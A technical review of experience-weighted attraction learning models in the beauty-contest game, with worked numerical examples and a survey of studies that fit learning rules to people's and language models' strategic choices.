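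The sensitivity λ determines how strongly the player favours numbers with high attractions. At λ = 0 every number is equally likely, and at a very high λ the player almost always picks the number with the highest attraction. The effect of λ depends on the size of the prize and on how many numbers there are. With λ = 3, a number with attraction 1 is 20 times as likely to be picked as a number with attraction 0. If one number has attraction 1 and the rest have 0, the player picks it 80% of the time when there are six numbers but only 17% of the time when there are 101. A value of λ estimated in one version of the game therefore can't simply be reused in another.

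In three sets of experimental data, Camerer and Ho generally estimated δ at around 0.5 and φ between 0.8 and 1, while κ varied over its whole range from 0 to 1. Galla and Farmer (2011) point out in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* that later estimates of δ range from 0 to 0.94, depending on the game.

### One update by hand

Suppose a player can choose 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, and the prize is 1. The settings are N(0) = 1, φ = 0.8, κ = 0, δ = 0.6 and λ = 3. The attraction of 30 starts at 0.5, and all the others start at 0.

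The player picks 30 in a group of eleven with p = 2/3. The ten opponents, who can choose any whole number, average 30, and their lowest choice is 24. The target is 20, so the opponent at 24 wins. If the player had picked 20, the target would have been 19.4 and the player would have won. None of the other five numbers would have won.

The experience weight becomes 0.8 × 1 + 1 = 1.8. The attraction of choosing 30 falls to (0.8 × 0.5 + 0) / 1.8 = 0.22, because the player earned nothing with it. The attraction of choosing 20 rises to (0 + 0.6 × 1) / 1.8 = 0.33.

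| Number | Chance in round 1 | Attraction after round 1 | Chance in round 2 | Chance in round 2 if δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0, 10, 40 and 50 (each) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The chance of choosing 20 nearly triples, although the player has never tried it and has won nothing. With δ = 0, it rises only to 0.14, and the chances of 0, 10, 40 and 50 rise just as much. The player becomes less likely to choose 30 but doesn't favor any of the alternatives. If the choices ran in tens up to 100, the expected guess with δ = 0 would rise from 45 to 48, because a player with no preference among those numbers averages 50. Forgone payoffs therefore drive the movement toward equilibrium.

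If the player picks 20 in round 2 and only 10 would have won, the chance of choosing 10 rises from 0.12 to 0.25. This increase is smaller than the one for 20 in the previous round because the experience weight has grown to 2.44, so the latest result counts for less.

### Older learning rules as special cases

With δ = 0, EWA is reinforcement learning. It accumulates the payoffs from each chosen number if κ = 1 and averages them if κ = 0.

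Setting δ = 1 and κ = 0 gives a form of belief learning called weighted fictitious play. To see why, apply the update repeatedly. Leaving aside the starting attraction, the result is

Aⱼ(t) = [πⱼ(t) + φπⱼ(t−1) + φ²πⱼ(t−2) + …] / [1 + φ + φ² + …].

This is the average payoff that number j would have earned over all past rounds, with less weight on older ones. A player who expected the next round to resemble one of those rounds, with probabilities proportional to the same weights, would calculate the same expected payoff. The model can therefore reproduce belief learning without representing any beliefs.

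At φ = 1, all past rounds count equally, which is standard fictitious play. At φ = 0, only the last round counts, so a player with a high λ gives the best reply to what the others just did. This last-round rule is known as best-response dynamics. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) treats it and fictitious play as opposite limits of EWA.

Applied to the example above, with λ = 3 throughout, the rules give very different chances of choosing 20 in round 2.

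| Learning rule | δ | κ | φ | Chance of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative reinforcement | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Averaging reinforcement | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| EWA as in the example | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Standard fictitious play | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Reply to the last round | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The last rule is close to taking one iteration step from the previous average, since the numbers that would have won usually lie near p times that average. A player who also remembers older rounds moves more slowly, because the winning numbers in those rounds were higher. Numbers below all past winning numbers have only their initial attraction, so the player reaches them mostly by chance.

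EWA's guesses therefore tend to fall more slowly than those of people, who most often reasoned two steps from the previous average in Nagel's sessions. Camerer and colleagues found that EWA and belief learning captured the general fall in guesses but underestimated its speed. The fit improved substantially when they added players who expect the others to learn.

EWA's equations don't by themselves push players toward equilibrium. Galla and Farmer simulated a simplified version of EWA in two-player games with 50 options and random payoffs. Under many settings, the players' choices cycled or varied chaotically and never settled. Pangallo and colleagues found that when incentives are weak or choices too random, players can settle on a random mixture far from equilibrium. In a beauty contest with p below 1, EWA players drift toward lower numbers because each round's winning numbers are usually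 below that round's average. At p = 4/3, the same rule would move them toward higher numbers.

### Where initial depth enters

The starting attractions determine the first guess, so initial depth enters the model through them. The update equation then describes learning. Researchers can estimate the starting attractions from first-round guesses or derive them from a model of initial reasoning.

Camerer and colleagues use the cognitive hierarchy model to set the starting attractions. For a player who thinks k steps, the starting attraction of each number is its expected payoff against the mixture of lower types that the player imagines. In a beauty contest, that is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. When p = 2/3, a one-step thinker's starting attractions therefore peak around the low 30s, while those of players who think further peak at lower numbers. All types then use the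 same learning rule.

This method needs only τ (the average number of steps) and λ to produce the first-round choices. In the beauty-contest data, it predicted choices as accurately as starting attractions based on the actual first round did. A model of initial depth could therefore replace the first-round data without losing accuracy, at least in this game.

The initial experience weight N(0) determines how long the starting attractions matter. With N(0) = 1, they count as much as one round of experience. In the worked example, they make up 44% of the new attractions after one round, 17% after three and 3% after nine. A player's initial depth therefore has little direct influence on the tenth guess. It can matter indirectly, because a group whose first guesses are low produces low winning numbers for everyone to learn from.

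### One winner and a hundred losing numbers

The beauty contest is an awkward game for this kind of model. In a group of eleven, ten players normally earn nothing each round. A guess that misses the target by one can earn the same as a guess of 100, so players can't tell from their payoffs how close they came.

Players also have too many numbers to try. In ten rounds, a player tests at most ten of the 101 whole numbers, and the best guess in round 10 is probably one they have never used. Reinforcement learning can find it only by luck. Camerer and colleagues note that reinforcement models learn far too slowly in this game because most players receive no reinforcement.

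They tested several models on data from ten-round games at p = 0.7 and p = 0.9, which students in Singapore played in groups of seven. They estimated each model on 70% of the players and used it to predict the choices of the rest. The last column of the table converts their results into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model assigned to the number a player chose.

| Model | Most likely number was correct | Typical probability of the chosen number |
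|---|---|---|
| EWA | 6% | 3.0% |
| Weighted fictitious play | 7% | 2.9% |
| Self-tuning EWA | 8% | 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6% | 1.3% |
| Statistical equilibrium without learning | 4% | 1.3% |
| Random choice | 1% | 1.0% |

Reinforcement learning did no better on the probability measure than a model with no learning. The three models that include forgone payoffs did about twice as well. EWA barely improved on weighted fictitious play, so the data show that forgone payoffs matter here but give little reason to prefer the more complicated EWA. Even the best model rarely predicted the exact number.

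EWA also treats the numbers as unrelated labels. If 20 would have won, that doesn't add to the attraction of 19 unless 19 would have won too. Several neighbouring numbers often would have won. In the worked example, any whole number from 15 to 23 would have beaten the opponent at 24. All nine have the same forgone payoff, so EWA reinforces 15 as much as 20, although 20 was much closer to the target.

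Identical opponents widen this range. If eleven copies of a language model all guess 30 at p = 2/3, any one of them could have won alone with a number from 8 to 29. If tied players share the prize, each copy receives only 1/11 of it, so with δ = 0.6 each of those 22 numbers gains more than six times as much attraction as 30 does.

Players must also know what the numbers they didn't choose would have earned. Nagel's players could have worked this out because they saw every guess, but Kader and Lee's models did not see every guess. A player who guessed 30 and lost when the target was 20 knows that somebody came closer, but not how close. If the lowest opponent chose 24, any number from 15 to 23 would have won. If the lowest opponent chose 21 and the average was the same, only 18, 19 or 20 would have won.

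Researchers have to assume values for the missing payoffs. Camerer and colleagues suggest averaging the possible values or using past results. Researchers could also credit only the number nearest the target, or give numbers less credit the further they are from it. The choice affects the estimate of δ. A low δ may mean that players couldn't tell which numbers would have won, even if they would have used that information.

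A player without this information might copy the winner or move toward the target, and EWA can mimic both habits. Camerer and colleagues describe copying a successful player as a rough way of guessing which choices have high forgone payoffs. They also show that EWA can resemble learning-direction theory if players assume payoffs rise steadily toward the best reply and reinforce numbers near their last choice more than distant ones.

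### Self-tuning EWA

The full model has many parameters, and their estimates vary from game to game. Self-tuning EWA replaces all of them except λ with fixed values or with functions of what the player has seen.

The most important function sets φ by measuring how surprising the others' latest choices are. For each choice k available to an opponent, h is the share of all rounds so far in which the opponent made it, and r is 1 if the opponent made it in the latest round and 0 otherwise. The surprise index and φ are

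S(t) = Σₖ (hₖ(t) − rₖ(t))²

φ(t) = 1 − S(t)/2.

If an opponent always makes the same choice, S = 0 and φ = 1, so the player keeps all past experience. If the opponent makes the same choice nine times and then switches, S is 1.62 and φ drops to 0.19, so the player discards most of what they had learned.

In a beauty contest, the others' guesses change nearly every round. If no choice ever repeats, φ(t) equals 0.5 + 1/(2t), which is 0.75 in round 2 and 0.55 in round 10, so the player eventually discounts old rounds by almost half each round. Camerer and colleagues lower φ a little further in the first few rounds, when people often learn quickly. Once the group settles on one number, φ rises back toward 1.

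The version used for the results in the table also lets δ and κ vary. In games like this one, δ equals φ, and κ rises as the player concentrates their choices on fewer numbers. A later version fixes κ at 0. It sets δ to 1 for choices that would have done at least as well as the player's own, and to 0 for worse ones.

With a single prize, the later rule for δ makes almost no difference. A player who loses earns 0, so every other number would have earned at least as much, and its payoff gets full weight. A player who wins gives no weight to numbers that would have lost, but their payoffs would have been 0 anyway. Apart from ties, self-tuning EWA in a beauty contest is therefore weighted fictitious play with a changing φ.

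### A simulated benchmark for language models

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis used self-tuning EWA alongside language models in two 2025 papers, first in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* and then in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*. In both, EWA is a separate simulated player, and they compare its guesses with those of people and language models. They took λ = 2.39 and τ = 1.5 from earlier work on human players in seven-player games and did not fit EWA to the language models' choices.

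The first paper compares 60 two-player games between EWA players with 25 two-player games for each of four language models, all with p = 2/3. The EWA players and GPT-4o both averaged 11.2. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 29.7, much closer to the human averages of 35.6 for students and 27.7 for professionals.

In the second paper, Trencsenyi and colleagues tested 24 combinations of language model, prompt and reasoning procedure. They measured how far guesses would have to move, on average, for each simulated distribution to match the human one. The distance was 22.3 for EWA and 14.3 to 23.0 for the language models, only one of which did worse than EWA.

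These comparisons provide little evidence about learning, because the games had only one round. Without an earlier round to learn from, the first guess depends only on the starting attractions and λ. EWA then amounts to a cognitive hierarchy model with random errors.

The benchmark's guesses also don't fit the stated settings. In the second paper, a win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, so starting attractions based on expected payoffs must lie between 0 and 1. With λ = 2.39, no number can then be more than 11 times as likely as any other. If guesses are whole numbers from 0 to 100, their average must therefore be at least about 23, but the reported average is 11.2, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A different payoff scale could explain the mismatch. The first paper defines a player's payoff as minus the distance from the target, and on that scale the same λ would produce much more concentrated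 guesses.

With two players, the lower number always wins, so if thinkers made no errors, everyone who took at least one step would choose 0. At τ = 1.5 that is 78% of players. The other 22% would choose at random, making the overall average 11.2. The simulated players never chose 0, though 23% of the human players did, so the match with the reported average is probably a coincidence.

The printed update formula also contains an error. Both papers divide by φ(1 − κ)N(t−1), but the formula in Camerer and colleagues divides by N(t), which equals φ(1 − κ)N(t−1) + 1. The self-tuning version in Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, also divides by N(t).

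Without the added 1, and with κ = 0 as in both papers, old attractions would never fade. In the worked example, 30 would keep its attraction of 0.5 after losing, and the chance of choosing 20 would rise to 0.53 instead of 0.31. The formula would also divide by zero at φ = 0 or κ = 1, so it could not represent either replying to the last round or cumulative reinforcement. The separate equation for N(t) in both papers includes the 1, so the omission may be only a printing mistake. The omission would not affect a first guess.

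The first paper also reverses the indicator I, printing it as 0 for the chosen number and 1 for the rest. This would give full weight to every forgone payoff, including those from worse choices.

Even a correct version may simulate human players poorly. Chmura and colleagues compared several learning models with the choices of 864 people in twelve two-player, two-option games, each played for 200 rounds. Self-tuning EWA best predicted a person's next choice from the actual history of play. But when simulated self-tuning players faced one another, their overall pattern of choices was further from the human pattern than the patterns produced by two simpler models.

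## Which learning rules fit language models' choices?

To test whether a learning rule describes a player, researchers find the parameter values that make the player's choices most probable, then compare the fit with that of rival rules. No one appears to have tested EWA this way on language models' guesses in a beauty contest. Trencsenyi and colleagues came closest, but they used EWA players as a separate benchmark, with settings taken from human experiments.

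Learning rules have been fitted to language models' choices in rock-paper-scissors, an inspection game, a naming game and repeated choices between two options, but not in a beauty contest. Players in these tasks have two to ten options instead of 101, and they don't have to predict an average.

### Rewards, beliefs and recursive reasoning

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) fitted learning rules to the choices that people and four language models made in two games.

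In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Each language model played the employee for 150 rounds against a program. Sohail and colleagues compared four rules by how well each predicted choices left out of the estimation. One was reinforcement learning, and another was fictitious play, in which the employee responds to the employer's past choices. In the third, influence play, the employee also allows for how the employer reacts to the employee's own choices. The fourth rule involves no learning, and the employee works at a fixed rate.

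In rock-paper-scissors, each opponent was a program that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 and played 40 rounds. The candidate rules this time included EWA, self-tuning EWA, reinforcement learning, fictitious play and two models of recursive reasoning. In Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment (CHASE), a player keeps updating an estimate of the opponent's level and chooses a move in response to that estimate. Theory-of-Mind k (ToMk) is similar, but the player updates confidence by a simpler rule. Sohail and colleagues compared the rules' likelihoods with a penalty for extra parameters, and each winning rule had a probability of at least 0.99 of being the most common one in its group.

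| Player | Best rule, inspection game | Best rule, rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | CHASE |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | ToMk |
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | CHASE |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | Fictitious play | Fictitious play |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | – |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Influence play | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No learning | – |
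| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | Influence play | – |

Neither version of EWA fit best in any group, and no other rule fit best in every group. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek looked like the simplest kind of learner in one game and a recursive reasoner in the other. A rule that fits a model in rock-paper-scissors therefore may not fit the same model in a beauty contest.

In the rows marked "predicting first", the model was prompted to predict the opponent's next choice before making its own. Forming a prediction is the first step of belief learning, so the prompt partly builds in the shift away from reinforcement learning. The shift occurred even when the predictions were poor. Gemini predicted the employer's choice significantly less accurately than a coin toss would have, yet influence play, the most sophisticated candidate, fitted its choices best.

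The two cases where reinforcement learning fit best are also weaker evidence than they appear. DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds, but when Sohail and colleagues simulated players with the fitted rule, those players worked 66% of the time. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 5% and 59%. Both models shirked almost constantly, and reinforcement learning described this poorly, though better than the other three rules did. The same could happen in a beauty contest if a model kept guessing 50, so a rule that outscores weak alternatives should also be tested by simulating players who follow it.

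The prompts showed only the last ten rounds, which would affect any estimate of how quickly a model discounts old experience. In a long game, a player with φ = 0.9 puts 65% of the total weight on the last ten rounds. A model can't put the other 35% on rounds missing from its prompt, so its estimated φ would partly reflect the ten-round limit.

### Letting a program search for the rule

Sohail and colleagues chose their candidate rules in advance. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, instead used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs. They kept simple programs that predicted the players' choices well.

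Wang and colleagues used data from 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 opponent programs. They had existing records for 411 people and collected 90,000 choices from each of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. They compared the discovered programs with random play, a neural network and an extended version of EWA by the probability each assigned to choices in games not used in the search.

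The extended EWA predicted choices better than random play, but the discovered programs beat it for people and for all four language models. The margin over chance was still modest. A simple program for Gemini 2.5 Flash typically gave the chosen move a probability of 0.49, compared with 0.33 for random play.

All the programs combine learned values for each move with a forecast of the opponent's next move. They differ in how they treat moves that the player didn't make. The programs for the four language models update the values of those moves using what the opponent did, while the human program updates only the value of the chosen move. In EWA's terms, the language models give weight to forgone payoffs. The human program still uses the opponent's past moves to forecast the next one and reply to it.

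The programs for people and gpt-oss-120b track only how often the opponent makes each move. Those for the two Gemini models track which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 uses the opponent's last two moves. Wang and colleagues think this difference explains why the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. They present the programs as hypotheses that predict well, without claiming that the models compute their choices this way.

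None of these programs includes an opponent who reasons about the player, so Wang and colleagues classify both people and language models as level-1 players. Sohail and colleagues found recursive reasoning in both people and GPT-5, but the opponents were different, which may fully explain the contrasting results. Sohail and colleagues also did not test a rule that tracked sequences of moves, so their fitting procedure would have matched a language model that used one to whichever available rule its choices most resembled.

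### Learning from a failed match

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) compared fictitious play with reinforcement learning in a naming game. Sixteen copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash formed a network in which each was linked to three others. In every round, two linked copies each picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw its last two, five or ten interactions.

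The two rules differ most clearly after a failure. Suppose a copy chose M and its partner chose Y. Reinforcement learning makes M less attractive but gives the copy no reason to prefer Y to the letters it hasn't tried. Fictitious play makes Y more attractive, because the partner may choose it again.

Fictitious play gave the copies' actual choices a higher probability than reinforcement learning did at all three memory lengths. The two rules had similar accuracy after the early rounds, but accuracy is a lenient measure here because Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted a prediction as correct if the chosen letter tied for first place. For example, if a copy remembers two interactions and failed with a different letter in each, reinforcement learning ranks the other eight letters equally, and its prediction counts as correct if the copy picks any of them. The probabilities are therefore more informative,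 and they favour fictitious play, which uses forgone payoffs. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not fit EWA itself.

The best reply in this game is to copy the partner. A language model that repeats the letter that appears most often in its partner's record will therefore fit fictitious play, whether or not it forms any belief about what the partner will do. In a beauty contest, copying the last average leads to a different guess from giving the best reply to it.

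### Following the latest outcome

A language model can use forgone payoffs and still base its choice on the results of only one round. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people one of four tasks. Each task was a choice between the same two options, repeated 100 times. After every choice, players saw what they had earned and what the other option would have paid. The language models either received the full list of past results in every prompt or had those results only in earlier chat messages.

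Horowitz and Plonsky then counted how often the choices matched three simple rules. The latest-outcome rule picks whichever option paid more in the last round. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a choice that earned something and otherwise switches. The third rule picks the option with the higher average payoff so far. These are the percentages of matching choices, averaged over the four tasks.

| Rule | Gemini, full list | Gemini, chat | GPT-4o mini, full list | GPT-4o mini, chat | People |
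|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest outcome | 84 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 62 | 76 | 71 | 88 | 50 |
| Highest average so far | 67 | 57 | 61 | 51 | 65 |

The language models matched the latest-outcome rule in 78% to 91% of their decisions, compared with 67% for people. But in one task, the risky option paid more in 90% of rounds, so a player who always chose it would match the rule about 90% of the time without learning anything. The clearest evidence that the models follow this rule is from a task in which each option had an equal chance of paying more. The models matched the rule in 87% to 100% of decisions in that task, and people in 58%.

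In a beauty contest, a player who uses only the last round responds to that round's average. The table compares a group of these players with a group that responds to the mean of all past averages, a simplified form of fictitious play. Both groups start at 50, with p = 2/3.

| Round | Reply to the last average | Reply to the mean of all past averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
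| 3 | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 22.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 17.5 |

Players in both groups think exactly one step beyond their estimate of the others' average, but those who remember only the last round finish far closer to 0. A strong recency bias could therefore make a language model look like a deeper reasoner than a person who gives more weight to earlier rounds, if we judge depth by how close the final guesses are to equilibrium.

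It would also make a group sensitive to a single odd guess. Suppose eleven players would have averaged 20, but one of them chooses 100 instead of 20. The average rises to 27.3, and if everyone replies only to that number, the next average is 18.2 instead of 13.3. All later averages are higher by the same proportion, so the group stays about three quarters of a round behind for the rest of the game.

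However, a recency bias determines only which round a player responds to, not how far the player moves. Gemini 1.5 Flash also played Kader and Lee's ten-round beauty contest, and its guesses fell by far less than one step per round. It may have followed each new average but stopped well short of a full step, or it may have given weight to older rounds after all. Its slow progress doesn't fit a full reply to the last average or the idea that recency always speeds up convergence.

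Win-stay, lose-shift is the best match for GPT-4o mini's choices in the chat version. Under this rule, identical copies that share the prize would keep repeating their first guess.

Horowitz and Plonsky tested two small models from 2024, so it is unclear how far the bias extends to newer models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did use older interactions in the naming game. In the less clustered networks, pairs of its copies matched in 99.6% of the final rounds when they saw two past interactions, but in only 85.2% when they saw ten. If the copies had looked only at the latest interaction, the extra history would have made no difference. GPT-5.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models also found patterns in rock-paper-scissors that a single round can't reveal.

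### Inferring a strategy and replying to it

The rules so far use past payoffs or past choices. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proposes that a reasoning model instead infers the strategy behind its opponent's choices. The model starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using and updates these probabilities after every round. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays the best reply to it.

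Kang includes the random draw because language models sample their answers and don't reliably choose the option with the highest expected payoff. The draw costs little once the evidence is clear. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the model gives strategy k a probability of qₖ, the expected loss compared with the best reply to all its beliefs is at most

1 − Σₖ qₖ².

The limit is the chance that two independent draws would differ. It is 0.42 when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

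Kang proves that, in an endlessly repeated game, players of this kind will eventually stay as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, with probability 1. The theorem assumes that the number of actions is finite, that everyone sees all the actions taken, and that each player eventually gives a nearly best reply to their own beliefs. It also assumes that no player begins by treating as impossible something that can actually happen, a condition called a grain of truth. For players who draw strategies at random, Kang also assumes that the opponent's true strategy is on a finite list, and that experience eventually rules out any listed strategy that would call for a different reply. A second theorem covers players who don't know the payoffs in advance and see only their own.

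Kang's theorem excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors, where no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, so it does not apply to the game in which Sohail and colleagues found recursive reasoning. A beauty contest with whole numbers has a finite number of actions, and everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium at p = 2/3. But Kader and Lee's models saw only the average and the target, and they played for ten rounds, whereas the theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes.

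The assumption that players come to act on their beliefs is also doubtful, since the models that Sobotka and colleagues tested often failed to do so. Their results give little reason to expect near-best replies within ten rounds, though they don't contradict a theorem about what happens eventually, because the games were finite.

Kang tested the idea by having pairs of Qwen 3.5 27B models play five games with two or three actions each, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The model either chose directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted the opponent's next action first, or followed the full procedure, in which Kang supplied a list of possible strategies and simulated future rounds to find the best reply. In rounds 190 to 200, both methods that involved a prediction produced equilibrium play 100% of the time in every game. The model without reasoning did the same in four of the five games.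 Reaching equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred its opponent's strategy, especially as Kang counted both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as successes in the prisoner's dilemma.

A beauty contest would separate inference from recency more sharply. If the last average was 30 and p = 2/3, a player who replies to that number guesses 20. A player who has worked out that the others reply this way expects them to choose 20 and guesses 13.3. This second player takes two steps from the previous average, as Nagel's players most often did. The older language models that Lu and Natarajkumar and colleagues tested mostly took fewer steps, so they look more like partial followers of the last result than players who had inferred a strategy. However, a guess of 13.3 would not prove inference, because a player can also reach it by extending a trend.

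### Results that depend on a small number of options

The evidence that language models use forgone payoffs comes from different models and two quite different games, so it should carry over to beauty contests. Forgone payoffs would matter more there because players never try most of the numbers. But the feedback has to let players work out those payoffs, as the opponent's move does in rock-paper-scissors, and the average and the target alone don't provide enough information.

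The effect of asking for a prediction should also carry over, since predicting its opponents' guesses helped GPT-4 in Zhang and colleagues' beauty contest.

Reinforcement learning is much less likely to transfer, because it learns too slowly when there are 101 numbers to try. Win-stay, lose-shift has a similar problem. A player with two options who loses can only shift to the other one, but a player who has just lost with 50 in a beauty contest has 100 other numbers to choose from.

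The extended EWA also needs a game with few possible moves, because it keeps separate attractions for each possible record of the last two rounds. Rock-paper-scissors has 81 such records, and a 300-round game visits each one 3.7 times on average, which provides some repetition to learn from. A two-player beauty contest with whole numbers has about 104 million records, so a player would almost never see the same one twice in ten rounds.

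Reasoning depth is harder to infer from choices in rock-paper-scissors than in a beauty contest. In a beauty contest with p = 2/3, players at levels 0 to 3 each choose a different number. In rock-paper-scissors, if a level-0 player chooses rock, a level-1 player chooses paper, a level-2 player chooses scissors and a level-3 player chooses rock again. Researchers can therefore distinguish level 0 from level 3 only by watching how a player responds over many rounds.

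## Can depth and learning be estimated together, and can depth itself change?

Suppose a group playing at p = 2/3 averaged 27 in the last round, and a player now guesses 12. The guess is two steps from 27, about 3.5 steps from 50, or one step from 18 if the player expected that to be the next average. Researchers can't choose among these explanations without deciding what the player learned from the last result, so they have to consider depth and learning together.

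### What would separate the explanations

Asking the player to predict the next average wouldn't help much, because anyone who guesses 12 as two thirds of a prediction must have predicted 18, however they arrived at it. One player might expect the others to respond to the last average, 27, by guessing 18. Another might extend a trend, if the average had fallen by a third from 40.5 to 27. A third player might have settled on 12 before the game and ignored the results.

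These players would respond differently to a different record.

| How the player reaches 12 | Actual record (40.5, then 27) | Last average 36 instead of 27 | Earlier average 36 instead of 40.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps from the last average | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| A fixed guess, 3.5 steps from 50 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One step from a prediction that extends the trend | 12 | 21.3 | 13.5 |

A person sees only one record, so researchers have to compare rounds and groups. With a language model, researchers can give each record to a fresh copy of the model.

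Two steps from the last average and one step from the last target give the same guess, because the target is always p times the average. No change to the record can therefore separate them. Only the player's written reasoning could show which number they started from.

The player's first guess also helps. If the player opened at 22.2, they took two steps then and may be taking two steps now. If they opened at 33.3, they may have moved from one step to two, or they may still be taking one step, but from a better forecast of the others' guesses. Researchers who disagree about whether depth changes mostly disagree about how to interpret the second case.

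### Two stages or one

One approach is to estimate depth from round 1, hold it fixed, and then estimate learning from the later rounds. This separates depth from learning because first guesses can't reflect feedback from the game. But each person makes only one first guess, and any error in the depth estimate affects the learning estimates.

For example, suppose a player guesses p times a forecast, and after each round moves the forecast halfway toward the latest average. The player starts with a forecast of 50 and sees an average of 27, so the forecast falls to 38.5 and the next guess is 25.7. A researcher who assumes that the forecast started at 40 will estimate that it moved only 12% of the way toward 27, while one who assumes 60 will estimate 65%. The true figure is 50%, so an error of 10 in the starting forecast can make a moderate learner look very slow or rather fast. Researchers risk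 this error whenever they assume that every player starts with the same forecast.

The alternative is to estimate depths and learning parameters jointly, choosing the values that make the guesses from all rounds most probable. This uses more data and accounts for uncertainty about each player's depth. However, later guesses usually outnumber first guesses, so a poor learning model can distort the estimates of initial depth.

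Stahl had a related problem when estimating initial depth and learning jointly from Nagel's data. Guesses become smaller and closer together over the rounds, which makes their probability densities much larger, so the fourth round had far too much influence on the estimates. Stahl corrected this by multiplying each guess by 50 and dividing it by the previous round's average, so that two steps of reasoning at p = 2/3 give 22.2 in every round.

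Stahl estimated that 42% of players began with a preference for zero steps, 21% for one, 28% for two and 4% for three, while 6% guessed at random throughout. The model's zero-step rule has a standard deviation of about 26 in round 1, so the 42% reflects many guesses that fit no other rule, as well as guesses near 50.

The two-stage approach suits language models better than people, because a model can be asked for its first guess many times, which gives a precise estimate of its starting point. But Stahl's method assumes that players differ in lasting ways, so using it on copies of one model could misclassify random variation as differences between types of player.

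### Different players in the same data

Researchers often estimate one set of parameters for all players. This can make it look as though players are learning when they aren't. Suppose half the players choose an option 80% of the time, the other half choose it 20% of the time, and nobody learns. The option's overall share is 50%, but a player who has just chosen it will choose it again 68% of the time, because that player probably belongs to the first half. In a pooled model, this would look like evidence that players repeat what they have done before.

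Wilcox (2006) showed in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* that pooling players with different parameters can strongly bias comparisons toward reinforcement learning and away from belief learning. Letting the parameters vary between players greatly reduced the bias, even when the researcher assumed the wrong pattern of variation.

Pooling can also hide learning. If half the players move from one step to two while the other half move from three to two, the average stays at two even though every player has changed. Stahl uses a similar argument to explain why Nagel found no general increase in depth. Three-step reasoning did badly in the early rounds and became less common, which offset the rise among players who started lower.

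Players in the same group also affect one another, because they all see the same average. If N players are in groups of m, and the correlation between two players in a group is c, their average contains about as much information as that of

N / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent players. Nagel's 67 players at p = 2/3 were in four groups of about 17. With a correlation of only 0.2, they would count as about 16 independent players. Eleven copies of a language model with a correlation of 0.9 would count as 1.1, so running more games is much more useful than adding copies to each game.

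A learning model accounts for some of this dependence because it includes the previous average. But it won't account for all of the dependence if it leaves out something else the players share, such as a confusing instruction.

### Testing the method on simulated players

A parameter-recovery check tests whether an estimation method works when the true parameter values are known. The researcher chooses the values, simulates players who follow the model, and runs the estimator on their guesses. If the estimates are far from the chosen values, the method can't be trusted on real players. In a beauty contest, the average that players see after each round must also be calculated from the simulated guesses. The check should use as many players and rounds as the real experiment, since a method that works with 300 rounds may fail with four.

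The guess of 12 shows how recovery can fail. If the simulated players take one step from the last target, an estimator that measures steps from the last average will estimate two steps and fit the guesses equally well. More data would only narrow the error bars around this wrong estimate.

Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players with known learning rules and tested whether four methods could identify those rules. All four had difficulty. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, say they limited their coverage of work that fits learning models to experiments because of this result, Wilcox's, and a lack of space.

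The problem can arise even when the learning model is correct. In *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, James and Reagle (2013) simulated EWA players in two bidding tasks and compared their choice probabilities after 50 rounds, without running an estimator. In a sealed-bid auction, a player who ignored forgone payoffs (δ = 0) and discounted the past heavily (φ = 0.4) could be statistically indistinguishable from one who gave full weight to both. In the second task, players stated a price and a random draw decided whether they traded. Players with the same parameters usually ended up with significantly different choice probabilities when the draws changed.

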